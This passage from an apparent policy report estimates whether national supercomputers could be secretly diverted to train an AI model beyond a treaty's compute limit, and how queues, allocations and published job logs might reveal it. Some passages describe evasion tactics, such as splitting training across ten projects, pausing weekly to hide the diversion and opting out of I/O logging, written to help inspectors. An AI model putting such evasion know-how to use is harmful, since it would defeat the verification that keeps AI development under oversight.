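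Much about these national awards is public. Cyfronet (2026), the Kraków centre that represents Poland in the consortium, published descriptions of the projects in its 2026 round. Finland has its own call for extremely large projects, and the LUMI website names the winners and their lead scientists. One of them, Minna Palmroth of the University of Helsinki, is using LUMI to simulate how the Earth's magnetic field interacts with the upper atmosphere. A physicist could read the list and judge whether the projects sounded real, which an inspector could not do from a job log alone.

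The shares are only accounting entries, though. CSC, the Finnish centre that operates LUMI, controls all the nodes, and no Polish or Norwegian official has the technical means to stop a Finnish job. Finland could physically divert the whole machine. But if it took much more than its own share, ten other countries and the Joint Undertaking would lose hours they have promised to named projects, and they can all check whether those projects received them.

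This makes LUMI much harder to divert than a machine whose host keeps the entire national share. Finland's own part might still be enough for a small forbidden training run, and co-ownership does little to protect that part. If the host acts alone, any of the eleven countries could leak what it is doing, but they would be much less likely to do so if they all hoped to use the finished model.

### Countries outside this arrangement

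The comparison with other national programs is rougher because it relies on their general arrangements rather than their current rules or award lists. The largest gap in the information is the percentage of computing time that a government can assign directly.

Germany shares the JUPITER supercomputer with the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which awards its part of the computing time through calls for proposals, while Germany awards its own. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of the national centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching, runs peer-reviewed competitions for large German projects and publishes descriptions of many of them. The federal government and the host states fund the centres. A federal minister who wanted to take over a machine quietly would therefore have to involve a state government, which the opposition might control.

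The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, part of the federal university ETH Zurich, runs Switzerland's national machine, Alps. It uses outside reviewers for ordinary scientific proposals and publishes information about the projects it supports. Yet one AI project, Apertus, took up to 38% of the machine's main partition. Other users didn't prevent the centre from giving it such a large block, but they had less reason to object than the victims of a diversion would, since the project was public and Swiss universities supported it.

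The UK built its AI Research Resource specifically for AI. Its main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government funds them, and UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, invites applications to use them. The government's AI Security Institute also uses the resource, so neither a large training job nor a government user would surprise the staff.

Japan allocates time on Fugaku and ABCI differently. RIKEN, a national research institute, operates Fugaku in Kobe, but a separate organisation selects many of the outside projects and publishes its selections. The science ministry can also designate priority research for the machine. Fugaku has no GPUs, which makes it less attractive for training a large model, although Japanese researchers have trained language models on it. AIST, another research institute, runs ABCI, a GPU machine for AI, and sells time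 on it to companies and universities. Customers don't need a scientific panel to approve each experiment, so an inspector would learn more from customer accounts than from a list of research awards.

China's system for allocating supercomputer time is the hardest to classify. The country has national supercomputing centres in cities such as Wuxi, Guangzhou and Tianjin, and machines at Wuxi and Guangzhou have each led the TOP500 list. But for several years Chinese centres have not entered their most powerful new machines, so outsiders are unsure how fast these are. It is also unclear who chooses the projects at each centre, whether the centres publish complete lists of awards, and how much computing time the national and local governments can assign.

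The centres may still publish their rules in Chinese, and only a careful search of their own pages could show whether public sources answer these questions. Until someone has done that search, an inspector has no basis for judging whether shared use protects a Chinese machine from diversion as it might protect LUMI.

The table orders the machines by how many governments or intergovernmental bodies have their own share of the time. Reviewers and individual users don't count, because they can't award hours on their own authority.

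| Machine or program | Parties with their own share | Who chooses projects | Are awards public? | What government can assign directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 12 | EuroHPC for the European share, each country for its own | National lists from at least Finland and Poland | 10% of the European share for strategic projects, no stated ceiling for emergencies or security; national shares vary |
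| EuroHPC machine with one host country | 2 | EuroHPC and the host country | Depends on the host for the national share | Same rules for the European share; national share varies |
| Other Gauss Centre machines | 1 or 2; federal and state governments both pay, but their separate shares are not established | Peer-reviewed competitions for large projects | Many project descriptions | Not established |
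| Frontier | 1 | INCITE's committee, the Department of Energy and the centre | INCITE and ALCC awards | The Department chooses ALCC projects, normally 30% |
| Alps | 1 | The centre, with outside reviewers for ordinary proposals | At least in part | Not established |
| Fugaku | 1 | A separate selection body for many projects, the ministry for priority research | Results of the main calls | Priority research; percentage not established |
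| UK AI Research Resource | 1 | UK Research and Innovation and the government | Not established | Not established |
| ABCI | 1 | AIST, largely through paid access | Not established | Not established |
| Chinese national centres | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

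## How large one project's share is, and how much a covert training run would need

A typical INCITE project on Frontier gets less than 1% of the machine's node-hours for the year. Whether that would be enough for a forbidden training run depends on how much training the agreement allows and how much training Frontier can do per node-hour.

### The size of one award

Frontier has two published node counts, 9,408 and 9,856. The larger is almost certainly the current one, because Frontier was available for 83.6 million node-hours in 2024, and 9,408 nodes could have supplied only 82.6 million that year even with no failures. Argonne National Laboratory's *Frontier ATPESC 2025* (2025) also gives the larger count. Over a full year, 9,856 nodes supply 86.3 million node-hours, and Aurora's 10,624 nodes supply 93.1 million.

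INCITE publishes a fact sheet for each winning project, with the hours it received on each machine. The table summarises 75 sheets for 2026, with each figure also given as a share of the machine's full year. (A few awards may be missing, since INCITE's announcement names one on Polaris that is not among these sheets.)

| 2026 INCITE awards | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 51 | 36 |
| Smallest | 250,000 node-hours (0.3%) | 100,000 (0.1%) |
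| Median | 700,000 (0.8%) | 790,000 (0.8%) |
| Mean | 737,000 (0.9%) | 815,000 (0.9%) |
| Largest | 1.4 million (1.6%) | 3 million (3.2%) |
| All awards together | 37.6 million (44%) | 29.3 million (32%) |

The totals fall short of INCITE's 60% because that percentage applies to allocatable time, which is well below the full year.

Of the 51 awards on Frontier, 44 are between 400,000 and 1 million node-hours. The largest of the 51 went to Sharon Glotzer's group at the University of Michigan, which simulates swarms of tiny flexible capsules. Aurora's awards vary more, and they include the largest on either machine, 3 million node-hours for a language-model project, AuroraGPT. Fifteen projects have time on both machines. One, a particle-physics collaboration led by Fermilab, has 3 million node-hours across the two.

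No single project comes close to controlling Frontier. A median award would keep the whole machine busy for about three days, or 80 nodes busy all year.

Awards may be getting larger. For 2026, INCITE expected to give projects 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on each of the two big machines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access*. For 2027, the top of the expected range is 2 million. INCITE suggests that anyone who needs less than a fifth of the average award may be better off with another program. On Frontier, a fifth would be about 150,000 node-hours.

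European awards are similar in node-hours but can take up more of a machine. EuroHPC counted 63 million node-hours for its 75 Extreme Scale projects, an average of 840,000 each. An award of that size would use about 3% of a year's node-hours on LUMI's GPU section, which has 2,978 nodes, each with the same four accelerators as a Frontier node. The comparison is rough because the European average mixes GPU nodes with CPU-only nodes.

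### From node-hours to training compute

Converting node-hours to FLOP takes a single multiplication:

FLOP = nodes × hours × 3,600 × peak rate per node × fraction of peak achieved

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The peak rate is the number of operations per second that a node could perform if its chips never had to wait. It is much higher for AI training, which can use 16-bit numbers, than for physics simulations, which often use 64-bit numbers for accuracy. AMD, which makes Frontier's accelerators, advertises about 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each one, so a node with four has a peak of 1.53 × 10^15.

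That comes to 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second for the whole machine. OLCF's slides give a lower figure, 9.95 × 10^18, which is probably a measured speed rather than a theoretical peak, because it matches Frontier's 2023 score on a benchmark that mixes number formats.

The last term is needed because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other nodes. A long run also loses time to crashes, after which it has to go back to its last saved state. A value of 30% is reasonable, although the evidence on Frontier is mixed:

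- The early Oak Ridge paper on training large models reached 38% of peak with 22 billion parameters and 32% with a trillion.
- The benchmark that ran at 1.38 × 10^18 operations per second on 4,096 nodes achieved 22%.
- A team building an AI model of turbulence reports 1.1 × 10^18 on the same number of nodes in its INCITE fact sheet, which is about 18% if it used 16-bit numbers.

All of these are test results rather than averages over months. The best check on a complete run comes from Apertus, the Swiss language model trained on Alps, whose chips are newer than Frontier's. Dividing its training compute by its GPU-hours gives a little over 30% of the chips' advertised peak.

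Take the climate scientist's job of 1,024 nodes for one hour. If she had used it to train a model at 30% of peak, the calculation would be:

1,024 × 1 × 3,600 × 1.53 × 10^15 × 0.30 = 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

At that rate, using about a tenth of the machine, she would reach 10^22 FLOP in six hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval and monitoring at that threshold.

A node-hour on Frontier provides about 1.65 × 10^18 FLOP, and a million node-hours provide about 1.65 × 10^24. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A median award would therefore be enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on nearly 2 trillion tokens. Training Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on its 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 4 million node-hours on Frontier, nearly three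 times the largest INCITE award there.

### What the proposed limits would require

The draft treaty's limits are low compared with the thresholds in existing law. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI treat training with more than 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risks, and gives its developer extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used the same threshold for its main reporting requirement.

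Negotiators might well adopt a threshold that regulators already use, although none of these laws is an international agreement or prohibits training above its threshold. The table shows what a training run at each threshold would require on Frontier at 30% of peak performance.

| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | Node-hours | Number of median awards | Time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
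| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty, approval and monitoring | 6,050 | 0.01 | 37 minutes |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | 60,500 | 0.1 | 6 hours |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty, ban | 605,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 6.05 million | 9 | 26 days |
| 10^26 | California's act, revoked US executive order | 60.5 million | 86 | 8.4 months |

Someone diverting a supercomputer would normally use part of it for longer rather than all of it, because the total computation can be the same. To finish in three months, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 280 nodes (3% of Frontier), a run of 10^25 FLOP about 2,800 (28%), and a run of 10^26 FLOP about 28,000, nearly three times as many as Frontier has.

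These figures are for a single successful run. A team also needs hours for trial runs and failed attempts, so a real project would probably use noticeably more.

### When the diverter has to take other people's time

If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a cheating user can reach it within an ordinary award. Of the 51 INCITE awards on Frontier, 32 are large enough to reach that limit at 30% of peak performance. No other project loses computing time, and the operator sees a project of normal size using its award.

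Large AI projects are also normal by now. At least nine of the 2026 fact sheets describe plans to train large language models or other foundation models:

- AuroraGPT plans models with 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. If Aurora's nodes did only as much useful work per hour as Frontier's, its award would be worth 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft treaty's ban. (The project probably won't spend all of it on one run.)
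- An Oak Ridge biology project has 750,000 node-hours on Frontier to adapt a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family to the study of genes and proteins.
- A medical project with the Department of Veterans Affairs has 700,000 for a 100-billion-parameter model trained on patient records.

The draft treaty would require projects like these to get approval or stop, so they would no longer help hide a covert training run. Under a looser agreement they would continue, and a forbidden run of similar size would look much like them.

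The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is easier to reach. Even the average discretionary award on Frontier in 2024, about 28,800 node-hours, provides nearly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. An agreement that required states to declare every run above that limit would have to rely on checking individual projects, because a violation would barely affect the machine's other users.

At higher limits, the diverter needs more hours than one project has. The next table converts several sources of hours on Frontier into training compute, again at 30%. Some of the totals are estimates based on the official division of the machine's time.

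| Source of the hours | Node-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Median INCITE award | 700,000 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Largest INCITE award | 1.4 million | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| All discretionary time for a year | about 6.5 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Available hours beyond planned allocations, 2024 | about 19 million | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| ALCC's share for 2026–27 | 20 million | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 60% of the machine for six months | 26 million | 4.3 × 10^25 |
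| All 2026 INCITE awards | 37.6 million | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| The whole machine for a year | 86.3 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |

A training run at a limit of 10^25 FLOP would be out of reach for almost any single team of users. The team would have to win about nine awards under different names, each with its own reviewers and reports. But the operator could do it without cutting the hours promised to any INCITE or ALCC project. It could use nearly all of the discretionary time, or about a third of the hours that Frontier had available in 2024 beyond its planned allocations. The first option would leave discretionary applicants with little or no time, and the second would take away extra time that other projects usually get, but few of those affected could show that they were owed the hours.

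A covert training run would use up the spare hours at around 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and probably earlier in practice, since some of those hours are on scattered idle nodes that a large run can't use. Beyond that point, the operator has to cut awards it has already announced or withhold ALCC time that the Department of Energy expected to give out.

A training run that reached a limit of 10^26 FLOP would need 60.5 million node-hours on Frontier, more than the 57.6 million in all of INCITE's 2026 awards on the machine and the whole ALCC share combined. The operator would have to stop most of the science on Frontier for a year. Applicants for 2026 asked INCITE for about twice as many node-hours as it awarded across its three machines, so many people would notice if almost no time was on offer.

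Shared use therefore offers the most protection if the agreement's limit on training compute falls between roughly 3 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the limit is lower, the diverter can often avoid taking hours promised to other projects. If it is higher, Frontier is too small to complete a forbidden run within a year even if the operator evicts every user, so shared use adds little protection.

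A strict agreement with a low limit may be right on safety grounds, because it would stop development well before the most powerful models. But it would lose most of the help that displaced scientists could provide, and inspectors would have to make up for that with records and measurements.

### How much the 30% matters

Halving the fraction of peak performance achieved doubles the node-hours needed. The table shows how this affects the lowest and highest relevant limits.

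| Fraction of peak | Node-hours for 10^24 FLOP | Frontier INCITE awards large enough | Whole machine's time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.21 million | 2 of 51 | 17 months |
| 22% | 825,000 | 19 of 51 | 11.5 months |
| 30% | 605,000 | 32 of 51 | 8.4 months |
| 40% | 454,000 | 40 of 51 | 6.3 months |

At 15% utilization, one ordinary award is no longer enough for 10^24 FLOP. Only the two largest Frontier awards would be enough, and a median project would reach about 6 × 10^23. But the run would still take only 1.4% of the machine's year, so the argument about displacement hardly changes, and two dishonest projects or a modest amount of extra time from the operator could supply the compute.

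The time needed for a 10^26 FLOP run depends heavily on the fraction. At 40%, the operator could finish in just over six months with the whole machine. At 22%, the run would take nearly the entire year, and at 15% it would be impractical.

A covert run could fall near either end of the range, depending on who is behind it. A team of users hiding its purpose can't openly ask the centre's experts for help with its training software and may have to use whatever nodes the scheduler provides, which would tend to lower the fraction. An operator acting on government orders could assign its best engineers and reserve a well-connected block of nodes, so 30% or a little more is probably the safer assumption for an inspector in that case.

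The node-hour figures also apply only to Frontier, which opened in 2022. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 of the same kind of chip as Alps. At the per-chip rate of the Apertus training run, all of JUPITER would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months. As research machines get faster, reaching a fixed compute limit takes a smaller share of each machine, so a cheater would have to displace fewer users.

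Better training methods have a similar effect, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. An agreement would have to lower its compute limit over time to keep ability capped at the same level. The limit could fall from 10^26 operations, which once required most of a national machine, to 10^25, which the whole of Frontier could perform in less than a month.

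## What months of training would do to the job queue

A covert training job that ran on 60% of Frontier for six months would use about 26 million node-hours. It would repeatedly need thousands of nodes at once from a scheduler that also assigns nodes to other users. How much those users would notice depends on the scheduler's rules and how busy the machine already is.

### How the scheduler ranks jobs

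The simplest queue is first come, first served, but it wastes much of a supercomputer's capacity. If the next job needs 5,000 nodes and only 3,000 are free, those 3,000 sit idle until other jobs finish. Schedulers reduce the waste by backfilling, or letting a small job go ahead if it will finish before the large one can start. This is why every job script must give a maximum running time. The scheduler stops any job that reaches its limit, so users tend to request more time than they need. This leaves fewer gaps for backfilling and makes queues longer (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems*).

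Backfilling favours small jobs, and the head start that OLCF gives large ones pulls the other way. Frontier's main queue has five size classes:

| Nodes requested on Frontier | Maximum running time | Head start in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1–91 | 2 hours | None |
| 92–183 | 6 hours | None |
| 184–1,881 | 12 hours | None |
| 1,882–5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
| 5,645–9,472 | 12 hours | 8 days |

A separate queue lets jobs of up to 64 nodes run for up to 24 hours. Only four of each user's jobs can gain priority in the main queue at a time. Besides the queue penalties for overuse, a project that has used more than 125% of its allocation can run only three jobs at once.

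Under its *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) considers more factors when it ranks jobs on Aurora: the job's size and running time, the program that awarded the hours, and whether the project has any hours left. Large jobs rank higher, and short ones gain priority faster. In most weeks ALCF also holds a Big Run Day, when jobs that use at least 20% of the machine get extra priority if their teams submit them by Sunday evening.

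The next table compares the largest ordinary jobs on three machines. The Aurora limits come from ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* and those for LUMI from LUMI's *Slurm partitions*. (Slurm is the scheduler software on both LUMI and Frontier.)

| | Frontier | Aurora | LUMI, GPU section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ordinary job | 9,472 nodes (96%) | 10,624 nodes (100%) | 1,024 nodes (34%) |
| Maximum running time at that size | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2 days |
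| Main influences on priority | Waiting time and size | Size, running time, program and remaining hours | Not published |

LUMI (2024) does not document its priority rules, may change them without notice to keep the machine full, and forbids users to exploit weaknesses in them. This is reasonable management, but a user who saw an unfamiliar project repeatedly jump the queue couldn't tell whether the operator had broken its own rules. Users of Frontier and Aurora could at least compare what they saw with those machines' published policies.

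Operators can also change their limits quite easily. In a short notice, *Changes to Aurora Queue Policy*, ALCF opened a restricted queue for large jobs to all users and moved the boundary between medium and large jobs. OLCF invites teams to ask for higher priority or longer running times than its rules allow. An inspector would therefore need to know why an operator made an exception before treating it as evidence of diversion.

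### A chain of jobs or a standing reservation

A training run occupying 60% of Frontier would need about 5,914 nodes. Each job is limited to 12 hours, so six months of training would take at least 366 consecutive jobs, each resuming from the state the last one saved. The team can submit each job in advance, set to wait for the one before it, and the scheduler can signal the program to save once more shortly before the time limit.

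The scheduler would record hundreds of jobs using the same number of nodes, most of them lasting just under 12 hours. On Aurora, the training would take at least 183 consecutive jobs. On LUMI it would take 92, and under the ordinary limits each job could use only about a third of the GPU section.

Long scientific simulations also use chains of jobs, and they need to survive breakdowns and maintenance. Abraham and colleagues report that Frontier averaged 665 hours, or about four weeks, between outages of the whole machine in 2024, so any calculation that lasts for months has to be able to restart.

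An ordinary project couldn't sustain a chain of this size for long. Each job would use about 71,000 node-hours, so ten of them would exhaust a median INCITE award in five days. After that, the 30-day penalty for overuse would far exceed the eight-day head start. The operator would have to give the project an enormous allocation or exempt it from the penalties.

Even with enough hours, the chain would probably have gaps between jobs. According to *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a manual from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, a job that depends on another doesn't gain priority while it waits for the first to finish. Unless Oak Ridge has changed this, each new job in the chain would become eligible to run with only its eight-day head start. A scientific job of similar size that had already waited a day would go first.

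The training would then pause until enough nodes were free again. Small jobs might have started on some of its old nodes in the meantime, and the scheduler would have to wait for them to finish. LUMI (2025) warns users that while the scheduler gathers nodes for a large job, the free ones sit idle unless there are enough short, small jobs to fill the gaps.

An operator could avoid these interruptions by reserving the nodes for the whole period. Reserving most of the machine for six months would look odd under OLCF's normal terms, though the operator could allow it. OLCF charges a project for all the reserved time, even if nodes sit idle, and cancels the reservation if activity stays below half for more than 30 minutes. Its example of a good reason for a reservation is a live demonstration at a conference.

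Individual users might find it hard to recognise a diversion. If a job requests a particular node and can't get it, Frontier's scheduler gives the same reason code whether the node is busy, reserved or broken. But the operator couldn't easily blame months of delay on repairs, because Frontier was available for 98.5% of 2024.

LUMI's managers have considered allowing long jobs for official purposes. An undated draft of LUMI's *Slurm partitions* includes a "strategic" partition for jobs of up to 404 nodes, about 14% of the GPU section, and up to seven days. The draft may never have taken effect. If a centre had such a partition, a training run there would need fewer successive jobs and would look less unusual.

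### What other projects would lose

Imagine a machine with 100 nodes, of which 90 are busy at any moment. If the operator takes 60 nodes, 40 are left. Even if the other projects kept all 40 busy every minute, they would get only 40/90, or 44%, of their usual computing time. If 10% of the remaining nodes were idle, as before, they would get 36/90, or 40%. In general:

Share of usual time left = (1 − share of nodes taken) × new utilisation ÷ old utilisation

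Utilisation is the percentage of available node-hours that jobs use. It was 86.66% on Frontier in 2024 and 94.7% on Polaris, according to ALCF's *Argonne Leadership Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment Report*. The table applies the formula to Frontier, first with utilisation unchanged and then with the remaining nodes at Polaris's utilisation.

| Share of Frontier taken | Time left to others at 87% utilisation | Time left to others at 95% utilisation |
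|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | No loss |
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 28% | 72% | 79% |
| 40% | 60% | 66% |
| 60% | 40% | 44% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

The first and third rows show the shares that three-month training runs of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would need. The right-hand column is probably optimistic for Frontier, because large jobs are already hard to fit together and would be harder to fit onto fewer nodes.

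Better scheduling could recover some of the loss. Romero-Ugalde and colleagues tested a method that shortens excessive time requests, using job records from Japan's Fugaku and the American machine Eagle. The method narrowed the gap between requested and actual running times by 20–26%, while cutting off fewer than 1% of jobs too early. That could improve backfilling, but if a diversion took 60% of Frontier, even perfect scheduling would leave other projects with 46% of the time they used in 2024.

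The queue would grow quickly at first. If training took 60% of the nodes and research teams kept submitting as much work as usual, the remaining nodes would finish only 40% of each day's work. The unfinished 60% would take them another day and a half, so the backlog would grow by that much every day. After a month, a new job would have about 45 days of work ahead of it. If the training took 28% of the nodes, the backlog after a month would be about 12 days. At 3%, it would be about one day, and Frontier's spare capacity would probably absorb it.

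The climate scientist's 1,024-node job would wait especially long because it gets no head start in the queue. In practice, the backlog wouldn't keep growing at this rate, because OLCF limits how many jobs each user can submit and some teams would give up or move their work elsewhere. Much of the loss would then be allocated time that teams couldn't use by the end of the year.

With 60% of Frontier diverted, only about 3,942 nodes would be left, too few to start any job in the top size class. Teams with the largest simulations could tell that something was wrong without any statistics. A careful operator might pause the training for one day a week to let these teams run their jobs. The training would lose a seventh of its time, but the pause would remove one of the clearest signs of the diversion.

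Whether projects missed their allocations would depend on how long the diversion lasted. Frontier had 83.6 million node-hours available in 2024 and had promised projects roughly 65 million. At that year's utilisation, taking 60% of the machine would have the following effect:

| Length of the diversion | Node-hours left for other jobs that year | Compared with the hours promised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 62 million | 95% |
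| 6 months | 51 million | 78% |
| 12 months | 29 million | 45% |

These percentages are slightly optimistic, because jobs run by staff and vendors would also need some of the hours. Still, the three-month case shows a weakness in relying on shared use as an obstacle to diversion. Users would be badly disrupted during those months, but the centre could still deliver nearly all the hours it had promised by the end of the year. An inspector who checked only annual totals might see just a small shortfall.

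The diversion's start date also matters. Abraham and colleagues explain that the extra month for old INCITE projects helps keep Frontier busy while new ones get going. An operator who began a diversion in January could take some of this time, which the old projects had no firm right to.

A more exact estimate would need a simulation of the real queue. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies, Incentive Structures* (Maiterth, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can reschedule recorded jobs under different rules and estimate the effect on power and cooling. An inspector could use similar software to test whether the operator's explanation for a long queue was plausible. The team used public job records from four machines, but the Frontier records are proprietary, so an inspector would need the operator's cooperation.

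### Large jobs and long projects are normal

A training run that used thousands of nodes would be one of many jobs that size on Frontier. OLCF defines a capability job as one that uses at least 20% of the machine's available nodes, and it wants such jobs to account for at least 35% of the node-hours used. Their share was much higher than that in both 2023 and 2024.

| Share of Frontier's node-hours used by capability jobs | 2023 | 2024 |
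|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 77.87% | 56.18% |
| ALCC | 90.50% | 53.57% |
| All projects | 79.08% | 57.55% |

Capability jobs' annual share of the hours used on Frontier is a poor way to detect a diversion, because it can change a lot for ordinary reasons. The overall share fell by more than 21 percentage points from 2023 to 2024. If a covert run had taken 60% of the machine for half of 2024 and the mix of other jobs had stayed the same, the share would have been about 72%, still below the 2023 level.

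Some scientific jobs are larger than the training run in this example. Abraham and colleagues describe a NASA simulation of supersonic flow that ran on 33,880 accelerators, or 90% of Frontier. The normal rules allow a job of that size, but for no more than 12 hours.

Other projects last much longer. OLCF's *Milestones in high-performance computing and scientific discovery mark an impactful year* (2025) describes a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ran simulations of the matter inside neutron stars "nearly continuously for eight months". OLCF doesn't give the number of nodes, but if the team's award was no larger than the biggest INCITE award on Frontier for 2026, it could have kept only about 240 nodes, or 2.4% of the machine, busy for that long.

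The NASA simulation was huge but probably didn't run for long. The neutron-star project lasted much longer but probably used a small part of Frontier at any one time, so neither case is a precedent for taking most of the machine for months.

### Language models trained openly on shared machines

Large AI training runs on shared supercomputers more closely resemble a diversion. In its review of 2025, OLCF publicized several AI projects on Frontier, including the weather model ORBIT-2 and models that search technical documents for nuclear licensing. Three language models trained on other national machines give a better idea of the scale.

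Apertus is the most demanding of the three. It used 38% of the main partition on Alps at its peak, but its total GPU-hours over roughly three months average out to 2,700 GPUs, or a quarter of the partition. Other users' jobs kept running alongside it.

BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. The run used 384 GPUs in 48 nodes for 117 days. BigScience's public job script requests up to 100 hours at a time inside a reservation, so a standing reservation for AI training has a precedent. The run took up nearly all of a recently added group of GPU nodes, but other users still had Jean Zay's older GPUs, which made up most of the machine.

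Japanese universities, companies and RIKEN trained Fugaku-LLM, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters, on 13,824 nodes of Fugaku. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, according to Maiterth and colleagues, so the run used less than 9% of the machine and left the rest available for other work. The project received its computing time through a government policy program. Training on 380 billion tokens would have taken about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval and monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

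| Model | Machine | Hardware used | Duration | Share of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Alps | Up to 4,096 GPUs | About 3 months | Up to 38% of the main partition |
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 384 GPUs | 117 days | Nearly all of the newest GPU nodes, but a small part of the whole machine |
| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku | 13,824 nodes | Not established | 8.7% |

These cases make a moderate diversion easier to explain. An operator that gave a quarter of its machine to one project for three months could cite Apertus as a precedent. But none of these cases took 60% of a machine for months, and in each one the operator could tell users what the training was for.

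### Which training runs would stand out

On Frontier, a covert training run would look unusual only if it were both large and long.

| Training run on Frontier | Node-hours | Closest ordinary use | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for 3 months | 0.6 million | One INCITE project | No |
| 90% for 12 hours | 0.1 million | NASA's simulation | No |
| 28% for 3 months | 6 million | Apertus on Alps | Clearly in each project's usage, but the queue might just seem busy |
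| 60% for 1 month | 4 million | None of the cases above | Users would notice, but might accept an explanation |
| 60% for 6 months | 26 million | None of the cases above | Yes, in both the queue and the projects' results |

The 28% case is the hardest to judge. It would use more than four times as many node-hours as the largest INCITE award on Frontier for 2026, so anyone with a list of usage by project should spot it. But an ordinary user would see only longer waits, which can have many causes, such as teams rushing to use up their allocations.

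A diverter could make the list less revealing by dividing the training among ten projects with about 280 nodes each. Normally all the nodes in a training run exchange results constantly, which is difficult across separate jobs. Some newer methods let groups of nodes train separately and combine their results occasionally, usually with some loss of efficiency. Each project would then look ordinary, but other users would still lose about a quarter of their computing time.

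## What published job logs and usage records show

A list of the hours each project used would reveal a large diversion more clearly than the queue does, and several computing centres publish enough records for an outsider to compile one. Argonne's records are the most useful here because they cover a current flagship machine and anyone can download them.

### Argonne's public files

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF Public Data* catalogues files on the facility's past and present machines, including job records for Polaris from 9 August 2022 onwards. For Aurora, an edition with data up to April 2025 has only a small file on the machine's operating status. The facility has since added a file of Aurora jobs from 27 January to 31 December 2025 (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, 2026) and a newer one covering 1 January to 16 July 2026.

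Each row describes one job. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility explains the columns in a data dictionary, and these matter most for finding a diversion:

| Column | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|
| Award program | Whether the hours came from INCITE, ALCC or discretionary time |
| Project and user | A code number in place of each name, which stays the same from job to job |
| Nodes | How many the job requested and used, and where they are in the machine |
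| Times | When the job entered the queue, started and ended, and the running time it requested |
| Reservation | The reservation's number, if the job ran inside one |
| Over-use | Whether a capability job ran after its project had used up its award |

The dictionary's examples come from Mira, an older machine, so Aurora's columns may differ a little.

If the climate scientist ran her simulation on Aurora, her row would show that a numbered project with an INCITE award used 1,024 nodes for half an hour on a certain afternoon, but not that the job had anything to do with climate. The "job name" column holds only a job number, and the dictionary has no column for the program she ran, the title of her project or the size of its award. The over-use mark applies only to capability jobs, so a project could exceed its award with smaller jobs without getting the mark.

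The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility also publishes a 58-gigabyte telemetry file covering the GPUs in each Polaris node from 1 January to 16 August 2026. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) shows how to match such measurements to jobs. Polaris measures its GPUs every five seconds and records the node and time of each measurement, but not the job number. The team therefore looked up which job was running on that node at that time for each of the 3.2 billion measurements from 2024.

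In one study, jobs typically drew about 400 watts of GPU power per node, out of a possible 1,600, and the chips draw half of that even when idle. A well-tuned training run that kept all four GPUs busy would draw far more. An outsider could therefore use power draw to shortlist suspicious jobs, although the list would also include efficient simulations.

### Which programs ran

Centres often have more information about a job than the scheduler records, because they use software that monitors programs as they run. One such tool, XALT, records which programs and software libraries a job uses, which could make it quite easy to distinguish a climate simulation from language-model training. Centres generally do not release these records.

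Darshan is a similar tool that records how a program reads and writes files. Snyder, Carns and colleagues, in *Expanding Community Access to Real-World HPC Application I/O Characterization Data Using Darshan*, describe a nightly process that has published more than 600,000 Darshan logs from Polaris. The process removes the names of the user and the program and scrambles most of each file name, but it keeps the job number, so an outsider can match a log to its row in the job file.

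A large training run regularly saves its entire state, and these huge, evenly spaced writes might show up in a Darshan log. But many simulations save their state too. Users can opt out by sending their logs to a private directory, and anyone running a covert job would presumably do that.

Argonne's live status page has listed running jobs with their project's short name and node count. An outsider who saved the page every hour could match its entries to the job file by size and start time, and so work out which project a code number stands for. But this would work only while the page kept showing names, and an operator could easily leave a job off it.

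### Records from other centres

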